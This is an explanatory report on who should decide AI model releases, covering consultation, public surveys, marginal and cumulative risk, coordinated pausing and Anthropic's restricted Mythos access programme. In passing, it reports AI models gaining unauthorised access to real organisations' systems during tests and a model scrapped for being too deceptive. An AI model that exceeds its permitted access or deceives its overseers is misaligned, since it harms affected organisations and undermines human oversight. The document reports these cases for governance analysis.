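A company can start by giving committee seats to people from other regions. This would be a change for committees whose known members mostly work in the United States. As members, they could read confidential test results and take part in decisions made within days. But a professor from Lilongwe does not formally represent Malawi's patients, and the other eight members of a nine-person committee could easily outvote one person.

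Consultation suits groups that the company can identify, such as hospital technicians, and it is already part of human rights due diligence. But the company usually chooses whom to hear and can ignore what they say. Surveys reach many more people, but most respondents have only a few minutes to think about questions they may never have considered.

In a *citizens' assembly*, people chosen by lottery hear from experts and then make recommendations. In 2021 the Global Assembly did this for climate policy with 100 people from around the world. Meta has worked with Stanford University on online versions, including one in 2022 in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Choosing people by lottery also helps when nobody knows whom a model will harm, because everyone has a chance of being chosen.

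Small populations can still go unrepresented. Malawi has about 0.3% of the world's people, so an assembly of 100 people chosen at random has about a one-in-four chance of including a Malawian. Organisers could reserve places for countries or groups at high risk. Assemblies take weeks or months, so they are better suited to setting general rules, such as when to give small utilities early access, than to decisions about a release due within days.

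Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, is an example of a body with binding power over some company decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy recommendations.

In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. That June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta followed the order but not the recommendation. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

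A similar board would struggle to decide on model releases. Meta's board usually hears a case after the event, when Meta can still restore or delete a post, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. A board might be more useful for appeals from people denied access. A water utility left off the access list for a security model could ask the board to order the company to add it, and the company could comply the same day.

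| Means | Who takes part | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the committee | A few people, for years | Confidential decisions about one release | They may know little about most of those at risk |
| Consultation | Groups the company can identify | Finding particular dangers | The company chooses whom to hear |
| Survey | Thousands of people, briefly | Learning how views differ | Little time to learn or discuss |
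| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery | General rules | Slow, and can miss small groups |
| Board with binding power | Appointed members | Appeals against single decisions | Usually acts after the event |

### What the large public surveys asked, and what they changed

The Global Dialogues draw on the widest public, at least in principle. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. The organisers ask a new set of questions every other month. Participants write answers in their own words and vote on one another's, so the results include reasons as well as percentages.

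In these rounds, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. About 55% trusted chatbots, but about 34% trusted the companies that make them. About 28% thought AI would make good jobs more available, while 55% thought it would make them harder to find.

In the eighth round, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about sharing the wealth from AI. For a worldwide fund, 69% wanted a large representative council in charge. To choose its members, 48% preferred expertise, 34% elections and 11% appointment by governments. These answers give some support to a committee with many nationalities, though the questions were about distributing money, not releasing models.

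The group is too generous in describing its 2025 participants as a representative sample of the globe. It says itself that the eighth round was not a nationally representative poll. Participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. They were also disproportionately urban and comfortable online, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly. There were an average of 16 participants per country, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

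Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When respondents were asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Whatever the reason, a company could find majority support for either public services or cash, depending on which question it asked.

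The group is turning people's answers from the dialogues into tests of how well models predict the views of people in different countries, says Zarinah Agnew, its research director. These tests could help expose a model that misrepresents Nigerians, for instance. But Agnew gives no example of a company delaying, restricting or changing a model because of the dialogues.

Anthropic's interviews were much larger. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude over one week in December 2025. It interviewed 80,508 people across 159 countries in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed list of questions with follow-ups, then sorted the answers into categories.

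Two-thirds of those interviewed were positive about AI overall. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Nearly 12% worried that companies restrict AI too much, and about 7% mentioned existential risk. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

All the interviewees already used Claude, so the interviews left out almost everyone affected only by other people's use of a model. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive. About 23,000 of the interviews were in North America, compared with about 2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has over three times as many people, so a North American was roughly 40 times as likely to take part. Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and led to a study of users'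 wellbeing, but it doesn't name any decision about a model that changed because of them.

The best sample of the three covers only one country. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the census. The margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% were worried about job loss, and 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

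That precision doesn't extend to the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. A committee would learn far more about people abroad from a random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world, which would have a margin of error of about three points. Anthropic plans to extend the survey to other countries. It links the findings to its proposals for government policy, such as compulsory safety testing, but doesn't report changing a release because of them. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic promised to report publicly what it does about the public's questions, which should at least make inaction easier to see.

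Smaller exercises have had clearer effects. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from this exercise to train Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some of the wording. Neither exercise decided whether a model was released, but both asked about rules that the company could still change. Asking people about their hopes and fears gives a committee no specific proposal to accept or reject.

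In the invented case, a committee could ask a random sample of people in the countries at risk whether they would accept the danger in return for the $10 benefit, after explaining both in their own languages. It should say beforehand what result would make it delay the release, and it should question hospital patients separately. The answers would be better evidence than a guess about hypothetical consent, but even if 70% agreed, the other 30% would not have consented.

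### What the United Nations can offer

The UN has the widest membership of any body discussing AI. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia, met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, which have few members on company committees.

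A committee can use the Dialogue to learn what worries governments and civil society groups it would otherwise never meet. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw agreement emerging that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. If a company has left a country off an access list, adding one of that country's water utilities does little good if nobody at the utility has the skills to use the model.

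The Dialogue can't approve a release or bind a company. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, was absent. Aneja and Gupta complain that the discussions seldom named those responsible for particular harms, including the frontier companies. National delegations speak for governments, so their attendance doesn't show that their citizens consent.

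The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, which opened the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks. The panel can give a committee a summary of the evidence that no AI company wrote. But it assesses existing research without recommending what anyone should do, and it doesn't inspect unreleased models, so a committee will still have to pay for tests to find out whether, for example, a model due next month is dangerous in Burmese.

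The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. A committee could submit its draft rules on access before then, ask delegations and civil society groups for objections, and publish its replies. At the current pace of releases, the committee will probably have to decide on at least one new model before the objections arrive.

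## One company's share of a risk that many create

Even if people in the countries at risk accepted the danger from one model in return for a $10 benefit, they would still face the danger from every other developer's models. Each company's committee usually sees a risk estimate only for its own models, if it sees one at all. If ten developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a disaster to one in 10,000, every committee can correctly report that its company is within that limit, while the world faces a yearly chance of about one in 1,000.

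A committee therefore has to decide how much of the total risk its company is responsible for, and whether the company may take a risk because others are already taking it.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models already available. In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for measuring marginal risk because many studies of downloadable models had not compared the models with what people could already find online. Restricting a model protects nobody if it only repeats what is in a library book.

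The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a committee attributes to a new model. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack on a country's water systems would be 1% if criminals had no AI, is 3% with the models they can already get, and would be 3.2% with the new one. The risk with the new model is 2.2 percentage points higher than it would be without AI, but only 0.2 points higher than it is with existing models. If the committee expects a rival to release a model next month that is just as useful to criminals, and takes that as its baseline, the new model adds almost no risk.

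One company can use several baselines at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its threshold for novel biological weapons partly by comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. It also allows a *marginal risk analysis*, which compares the risks from Anthropic's models with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This second baseline changes as rivals release new models.

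The practical case for a moving baseline is strong. If criminals can already attack hospitals with a rival's model, withholding an equivalent one deprives its users of its benefits without saving any patients. Anthropic adds that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

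### How small steps add up

The trouble is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose existing models cause an expected 1,000 deaths a year, and each new release raises the total by a tenth. After ten releases, the total has multiplied by about 2.6:

1,000 × 1.1^10 ≈ 2,594 expected deaths a year

Every committee truthfully reported an increase of 10%. But the first release added 100 deaths a year, and the tenth added about 236. With several developers each releasing models every few months, ten releases could take less than a year. Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would show the trend. If the companies had agreed to stop before the total was 50% above its starting point, they could have made only four of the ten releases.

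A release may lower the total risk, for example if the model finds software flaws for defenders. But if each committee looks only at the latest release, none of them will know whether the total risk is rising or falling.

American air pollution law takes the opposite approach to marginal-risk reasoning, which makes it easier to add to a danger that is already high. Where the air already violates federal standards, the rules are stricter for newcomers, and a large new factory generally has to secure cuts from other sources that at least offset its own emissions. Ordinary safety standards don't use a moving baseline either. The international guide that Ziosi and colleagues rely on defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, not by comparison with competitors' products.

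Marginal-risk reasoning is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse. Criminals choose among tools, so a second tool may add little risk, but one company's accident does not replace another's. If two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a disastrous accident, the second adds almost a full percentage point to the total risk. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

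### What the frameworks allow when a rival goes first

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did, but it rewrote this policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection. The version in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

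The policy makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
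| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one developer is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

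These clauses may soon matter. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of November 10 announcing that Anthropic had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold.

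Anthropic's policy includes a useful check. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. When the company relies on such an analysis, it must also compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. The trustees could use their vote to ask for the total increase in risk since a fixed date, as well as the latest increase.

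In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He also argues that going back on earlier promises makes coordination between developers harder. The second complaint is more serious here, because a promise that depends on what rivals do can influence them only if they believe it.

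OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, if every company only has to be a little more careful than the least careful one, the standard for the whole industry depends on how careful that company is.

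The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Making adoption conditional makes some sense for protection against theft, because if five companies hold equivalent models, a thief will try the least secure one. It makes less sense for finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is useful to know regardless of what other companies do.

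*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. None stated a tolerance that combined a harm's severity with its likelihood, so outsiders cannot add up the risks the companies accept. The assessment covered what companies had written, not what they did, and it predates Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

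### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can create a problem even if all of them are careful and mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it tends to be the one who is most optimistic about it, and that person is often too optimistic. Auctions have a similar problem, because the company that wins an oil field is often the one that most overestimated how much oil is there.

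Imagine that five companies have similar models, and that releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe, and they err independently. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. With 20 companies, it would be 88%. To bring the chance of a release among five companies down to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

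Nuclear physicists faced a similar situation in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their measurements of uranium fission secret because he feared Germany might build a bomb. Several in the United States were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results. Within weeks, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible uses of fission.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They can share and discuss their evidence, or follow a group decision such as a majority vote. Someone who cannot consult the others can still consider what being the only one in favour would imply. In the example, suppose the release was equally likely to be good or harmful before anyone examined it, and each company is as likely to misjudge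 a good release as a harmful one. If only one of the five companies thinks it is safe, the odds are 729 to one that it is harmful.

One objection to conformity is that it can also block good releases. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that a good release happens if at least one company goes ahead.

| Who must approve | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that nobody makes a good release |
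|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule looks effective here mainly because the example assumes that companies make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same English-language tests, all five may miss the same danger in Burmese. If they always err together, the chance of a harmful release is 10% with or without a vote, and the vote only makes the mistaken decision seem more credible. Companies also have commercial reasons to vote against a rival's product.

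A committee can get some of the benefit of giving rivals a vote by asking, before a release, whether another developer has held back a similar model and why. For example, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was too deceptive, other companies had reason to check their own models more closely for deception.

### "Someone else will do it"

The argument from replaceability is that a company may release a dangerous model because another developer will release an equally dangerous one whatever the company decides, so the company's release adds little harm, and acts that add little harm are permissible.

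The prediction that another developer will release a similar model is often plausible, but the benefit of waiting depends on how likely that release is and when it would happen. In the invented case from the previous sections, releasing a model today would lead to 400 deaths that a six-month wait would prevent. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model tomorrow, waiting still saves 40 lives on average. If a rival is certain to do so in three months, waiting saves about 200 lives, assuming the attacks are spread evenly over the six months.

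Companies tend to forget that replaceability also applies to benefits. If a rival's model would give criminals the same help, it would probably give users much the same help too. With a 90% chance of a rival's release, the expected deaths that the company's release adds fall from 400 to 40, and the expected gain to users falls from $3 billion to $300 million. Both shrink by the same proportion, so any method that adds up gains and losses still leads to the same decision. The company's own revenue doesn't shrink like this, because the rival would get those sales if the company didn't release its model.

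The claim that rivals will act "whatever we decide" is doubtful for a leading developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by taking part, because other companies copy its safety practices when they see that those practices attract recruits. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. A company that claims credit for changing its rivals' behaviour can't also treat that behaviour as fixed when it assesses its own releases.

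Courts have heard the same argument about fossil fuels, with mixed results. In 2019 an Australian judge rejected a proposed coal mine near the town of Gloucester. The developer had argued that other mines would supply the coal anyway, but the judge found that it hadn't shown this. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court overturned an order for Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, including those from its customers. The court reasoned that Shell could comply by no longer reselling some fuel, which other traders would then sell instead. Both decisions seem reasonable, because there was much better evidence that existing traders would replace Shell's sales than that unbuilt mines would replace the Gloucester coal. A rival's unreleased AI model is more like the unbuilt mines.

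Even a correct prediction about rivals only helps with misuse, because a rival's model doesn't reduce the danger of the company's own accidents.

An act may be wrong even if it causes little *extra* harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shot changes whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

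If criminals need only one of two equivalent AI models to kill 400 people a year, each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would save nobody. Their marginal contributions add up to zero, although the two models together make 400 deaths possible. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint result takes every order in which the parties could have arrived and averages what each party adds. Whichever model comes first adds 400 deaths and the other adds none, so each company's share is 200. These shares would be a sensible basis for dividing the cost of protecting hospitals, for instance, but they don't measure how many lives either company would save by acting alone.

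Bernard Williams (1973) described a case closer to Anthropic's reason for existing. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. The argument for accepting depends on George working less zealously than the other chemist would. A careful AI company can't use this argument if it releases models as dangerous as its rivals' models, at the same speed and with the same safeguards.

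The replaceability argument is sound when an equivalent model is already available, nobody can recall it, and the danger is misuse. When the rival's model is only a forecast, the committee should reduce both harms and benefits by the probability that the rival's model will appear.

### A shared limit and a common baseline

The most direct remedy is a *risk budget*, a limit on total risk divided among those who create the risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a risk budget among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. Companies could divide one among themselves. If the world limit were 500 expected deaths a year from misuse, five developers might get 100 each, and a developer that wanted to release a riskier model would have to reduce the danger from its existing models.

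Nobody can run such a scheme well yet. A factory can measure its emissions, but estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that any company could make its own estimate fit the budget. Equal shares might favour small developers, while shares based on past sales would reward whoever had taken the most risk. Some developers would probably not join. Stelling and colleagues note that six companies promised to publish safety frameworks and did not, and that others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither promised nor published one.

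A common baseline would be easier. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an agreement with President Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that each company will appoint an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee its safeguards. Each company is responsible only for its own technology, so nobody is responsible for the combined risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement has no common auditor or single testing method, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to choose a baseline date and a shared set of tests, so that every committee could see how much the risk had risen since then.

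### Slowing down together

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a five-step scheme that would link companies' decisions more closely. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. The developers then study the danger and put protections in place, and resume only once they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law.

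The main doubt about a voluntary pause is whether companies would keep to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. If that is right, a voluntary pause would soon collapse. But a company might prefer to slow down if it could be sure that its rivals would too. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and reliable promises and inspections could then be enough to sustain a pause.

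Evidence supports both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models' abilities more slowly, and Altman agreed. OpenAI had already paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and remained one of the leading developers, so a short pause by one company is not ruinous. But a year-long pause would be much harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with such commitments badly needs new revenue.

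The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan for making promises easier to check. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to its employees', and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Under competition law, an agreement among rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. A committee could ask for legal advice and draft terms now, before a dangerous result makes a pause urgent. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly argues for "building the brakes", so that developers have the option to slow down if the evidence for it gets stronger.

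A limit set by a regulator would avoid much of the cartel problem and bind companies that would rather not take part. Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If one regulator decides for all five companies in the earlier example, and is as likely to err as any of them, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41% to 10%. But the chance that a good release is blocked rises from almost nothing to 10%, so companies and the public would need a way to challenge the regulator's decisions.

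Even a good American regulator couldn't control what a Chinese developer releases. Amodei has called for coordination with China on safety, but he also wants to keep restrictions on selling China advanced chips, and he rejects any slowdown that would let it overtake the United States. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have inspected each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. An AI treaty would need something inspectors can count as easily as missiles, and the computing power in large data centres is probably the closest equivalent.

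## Withholding a model or a finding: who is left unprotected

Keeping a dangerous model from criminals can also keep it from people who need its protection, such as a water utility waiting for a software fix. This conflict is sharpest with models that find software flaws, because defenders and criminals need the same skill.

Anthropic faced this conflict in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding serious software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

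### From 50 partners to 200

On April 7 Anthropic gave a small group access to the model instead of releasing it. It named 11 partners, all American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

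The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors reportedly supported a limited release, which fits their task of looking after people who have no contract with the company. Their support doesn't show which people they had in mind, since even a short list of organizations given access could include a bank in Nairobi.

Another possible reason for the short list, suggested by Fortune (2026), is that the model is too expensive to offer widely. Early estimates put its price at about five times its predecessor's. A committee needs to know which reason applies. If the concern is misuse, it should ask whether each applicant can keep the model secure. If computing power is scarce, the company is rationing access, and charging whatever customers will pay would put American banks ahead of African hospitals.

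European officials soon complained that they could not tell what threats to expect. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reports that a spokesman for the Dutch agency said it was hard to verify what the flaws would do without technical details. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had tested the model and published its assessment within a week of the announcement.

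In May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the European Commission had not yet begun discussing access. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On June 1, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join the programme.

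The next day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic declined to name the new ones. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any of them are in Africa.

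### The 100-million-person test

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the clearest public sign of how the company chose its partners, although Anthropic doesn't call it an admission rule.

This test is good at picking out shared software. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Malawi that runs Linux can install the same repair, even if nobody in Malawi is on the list. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A committee that counts everyone equally and has only 50 places should probably give most of them to organisations that maintain shared software, even if nearly all are American.

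The test works poorly for local systems. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million people. Malawi has about 22 million, so an attack that shut down every computer in the country would still fall far short of that number. If a local contractor wrote the software that controls a water utility's pumps, partners in California won't read that code, and a shared repair won't fix it.

It also counts the people affected without considering how badly an attack would hurt them. A day without a photo-sharing service could affect 100 million people, and so could a week without clean water. Nor does it consider how much difference access would make. A committee could estimate that with a simple formula:

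people protected = people an attack would affect × (chance of an attack without access − chance with access)

Suppose a large software company has 100 million users and a 2% chance of a major attack this year. Because it already employs hundreds of security engineers, access to the model would lower that chance only to 1.5%, which would protect 500,000 people on average. Suppose also that a mobile-payment system in East Africa has 20 million users and a 10% chance of a major attack, which access would cut to 5%. That would protect a million people on average, so the payment system should get access first, even though it has a fifth as many users.

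These invented numbers apply only if the payment company has staff who can use the model. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Bulelani Jili, who studies technology policy in Africa, links models like Mythos to questions of institutional capacity as well as access.

### Repairs can expose people who are slow to install them

Even when people everywhere use the same software, a repair protects only those who install it. A published repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A utility that installs updates twice a year would be open to such an attack for three months on average. Each of the 10,000 discoveries could therefore put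 that utility at greater risk until it installs the repair.

This happened on a large scale in 2017, without AI. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March, but many hospitals in England, a rich country, still had not installed it in May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service.

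Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and that it plans to shift its support towards that work. Its original offer favoured finding flaws, with up to $25 in credits for using the model for every dollar donated to open-source security groups. Helping a small utility install repairs may well do more for people abroad than spending the same amount on more scanning at Microsoft.

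A utility can also benefit from the model without having access to it. A national cybersecurity agency could use the model to scan the code of a hundred utilities and help fix the flaws it finds. Only the agency would need access, so 99 fewer organisations could lose control of the model.

### How long the list should be

The case for a short list is that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A public release would have let criminals find many of the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who has no stake in the programme, accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

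Every extra partner also adds risk. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting a criminal use the model, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. However, the partners use Mythos over the internet and don't hold a copy, so Anthropic can cut off the criminal's access, though the criminal might keep any flaws they had already found.

However, the head start is short. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools. Two hundred partners are at most one in a thousand of those. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities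 to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A defender on neither company's list could have no time to prepare before criminals attack with a model that another developer released without safeguards.

Other critics object to who makes the decision, however long the list is. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. An anonymous, self-published paper, aieonme's *Claude Mythos*, points out that none of the named partners came from the Global South and calls the list an act of "international allocation without an international mandate". Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) describes anxiety among middle powers (countries with some influence but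 no frontier developers) and argues that they are stronger working together. They could, for instance, ask for access through one shared security centre.

OpenAI has used this discontent to its advantage. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments, promised European officials that OpenAI would be "democratising access" to defensive tools, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The offer was useful to Europe and also good marketing. It covered "trusted actors", so OpenAI would still decide who qualified.

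The usual reply to these critics is that wide access also helps attackers. A criminal gang could apply for access while posing as a small security firm. A government could ask for the model to protect its hospitals and then use it to break into its opponents' phones, which is the sort of risk that human rights due diligence should catch. The victims of these attacks matter too, and many of them live in the countries that a longer access list would add.

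Equal standing therefore means that a patient in Malawi should have as strong a claim to protection as a patient in Ohio, not that every country should have the model. A company could meet that claim better by letting a few carefully chosen agencies use the model to scan and repair systems for thousands of others than by handing out 2,000 accounts. It would also have to publish which countries those agencies cover, so that people can see the gaps and ask to fill them.

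### The export-control order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block or limit risky work such as hacking. Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, lacked some of those safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

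Three days after the release, the US government barred every foreign national from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

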